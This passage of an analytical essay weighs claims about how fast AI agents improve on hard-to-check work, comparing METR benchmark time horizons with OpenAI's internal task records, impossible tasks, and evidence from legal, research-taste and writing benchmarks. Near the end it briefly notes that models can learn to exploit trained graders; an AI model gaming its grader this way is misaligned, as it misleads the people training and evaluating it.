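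He also compared the company records with the best model available anywhere on September 1. He estimated that model's horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons in this comparison from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than measuring them directly. One objection he considers is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and METR's November results can be used to test how much this matters. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the best public models' 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to a horizon of about 5.4 hours at 80% success. This is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 36 times Google's 9 minutes.

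Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 therefore look reasonable and don't depend much on the extrapolation from ECI. The ratios of 133 and 177 look too high, at least for public models, because 26.7 hours at 80% success is about five times as long as METR's results imply.

Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. This affects the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's records with the best model from any company, but it shouldn't affect the ratios for matching models. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable records, so the gap at Anthropic could be larger or smaller.

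The choice of 80% also affects the result. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. At 50% success, METR's benchmark horizon is only about 12 times OpenAI's internal one. The gap is wider at 80% because success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's records than on METR's benchmark.

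Part of the remaining difference may come from how each organisation measures human time. METR's testers are new to each project, and in its small experiment newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know its systems, a task rated at 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers 1 to 3.6 hours. That would reduce the 27-fold gap to between 1.5-fold and fivefold. The full gap would still matter to someone deciding what to delegate, but it would not mean that models were much worse at OpenAI's tasks than at METR's.

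### Tasks that nobody could complete

Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a bug that doesn't exist or to find an improvement where none is available. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, which employees can't do in advance with their own work.

If a share *u* of tasks is impossible and an agent completes a possible task with probability *P*, its overall success rate is

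(1 − *u*) × *P*

With 10% of tasks impossible, the agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, only much shorter tasks have a success rate that high. With a slope of 0.6, impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizons as follows:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon is too short by | 80% horizon is too short by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
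| 15% | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 19% | 1.7 times | 32 times |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent could score at most 80%. So if 19% were impossible, that would account for nearly all of Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% success, but not for the gap at 50%. Removing that many tasks from OpenAI's October figures would raise the success rates to 57% and 43%, which implies a 50% horizon of about 4 hours, while METR's is 27 hours, nearly seven times as long.

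Nobody has published the share of OpenAI's tasks that are impossible. Giving a sample of the tasks to human researchers would help estimate that share, and would also show whether 80% is a fair standard. On the longer tasks in METR's original study, people succeeded in only about half of their attempts.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. OpenAI's records support Naam on this point, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of automated checks, because the tasks also differ in their instructions, subject matter and how much the agent needs to know about the company.

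### Is the gap growing?

Naam's more important claim for sustained progress is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's March and October figures gives a similar result at 80% success, but not at lower success rates:

| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time |
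|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 35% success, OpenAI's records show growth almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while at 80% there is hardly any growth.

The bottom row is the least reliable. The success rates cover tasks of two to eight hours, so estimating an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes means extending the curve far beyond the data. Each curve is also fitted to only two points, so it passes through both exactly, and the fit can't show whether the curve has the right shape.

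The success rates can be compared with METR's trend without calculating a horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the trend implies that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on a task of fixed length would rise about 3.2-fold over seven months. In OpenAI's records, the odds rose 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, agents improved on these tasks about as fast as the benchmark trend predicts.

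These results can be reconciled with Naam's if some tasks are impossible, because the 80% horizon would then stay short even while agents got much better at everything else. If 19% of tasks were impossible in both months, the 50% horizon on the others would have doubled about every four months. But persistent unreliability on easy tasks would also keep the 80% horizon short, and that would be a real weakness, because an agent that fails one short task in five needs constant supervision even if it can occasionally finish a day's work alone.

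The records are good evidence that agents do worse on research tasks at OpenAI than on METR's benchmark. They are not clear evidence that progress on these tasks is slower overall, though it may be slower at high levels of reliability. To measure the rate of progress properly, OpenAI could save a random sample of delegated tasks, with the code as it stood at the time, and give each new model the same sample. Changes in the work researchers delegate would then not affect the results.

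### Todd's case for progress across the board

Todd argues that people who expect AI to stall on hard-to-check work are mistaking low current performance for slow improvement. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such work. His estimate is closer to Naam's than their opposing conclusions suggest, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold amount to 18 and 19 months of progress. They disagree about whether the lag will stay that short. If the internal 80% horizon doubled only every 19 months, it would take about eight years to reach the current benchmark level.

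His best evidence comes from tests that apply the same standard to successive models. Besides LMCA, he cites another evaluation by Redwood Research, in which models comment on notes about AI alignment research and people grade the comments. It shows a similar improvement. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

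The legal result is hard to turn into a rate of progress. GPT-5.4 might have been close to completing many of the tasks or far from completing any, as with MirrorCode's largest programs. A score of 16% also leaves most of the work undone, though the result doesn't suggest a plateau.

Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments. A model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well another model performs after further training. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less compute. Performance on the benchmark began to rise faster around the start of 2026. The benchmark is essentially an optimisation task with no top score. It measures a kind of judgement, but only for decisions whose results a computer can measure soon afterwards, so it can't show how well a model would choose a research programme that takes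 three years to produce results.

No automatic test can score creative writing, so the evidence comes from readers. Ratings on Text Arena, where people compare answers from different models, have risen steadily apart from a temporary drop with Claude Opus 4.8. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated passages to ones by famous authors more than half the time. These results show that models can write passages people like, but they are weaker evidence about whole books, where a plot or argument has to hold together for hundreds of pages.

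Todd's figures on the use of AI are even less direct evidence. He reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, but this could reflect lower prices or better marketing as well as better models. He also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue, so on average each earns less than half as much as other books. People may also have written most of the text in many of them.

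He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities, though probably still fast. That is a reasonable reading of his evidence, which makes a complete halt in progress on hard-to-check work look unlikely. But few of the measures could detect a modest difference in pace. A model's agreement with philosophers, its share of completed legal tasks and its rating from readers are on different scales, and none measures work in hours. METR's Matt Putz likewise expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Maintainers' decisions about AI-written code are one of the few cases that allow a direct comparison of pace. Their acceptance rate was well below the test scores but may have risen about as fast.

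### Why gains might carry over

Todd gives two reasons to expect continued progress on this work. One is that checkability is a matter of degree, so existing training methods should still work on tasks that are hard to check, though more slowly. The other is that models generalise, so training on checkable tasks also improves them at other things.

The extra training time depends on how many grades are needed. At ten minutes each, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's training run would take one expert working full time more than 400 years to grade. The 66,000 pairs of answers used to train its helpfulness grader would take five or six years, which a large company could afford. But models can learn to exploit trained graders, and expert judgement is least reliable on questions where even good researchers disagree.

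Generalisation from checkable tasks to judgement tasks would avoid much of this cost, and some probably occurs. An agent that learns to notice its own mistakes while repairing software might do the same when reviewing an argument. However, Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Successive models have improved on LMCA, but their scores can't show how much of the improvement came from generalisation, because developers change many other things between releases. To isolate the effect, a laboratory could train a copy of one model further, using only checkable programming and mathematics tasks. Experts could then grade research proposals from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. If the copy's proposals were no better, progress on such work would have to come from something other than more training on checkable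 rewards.
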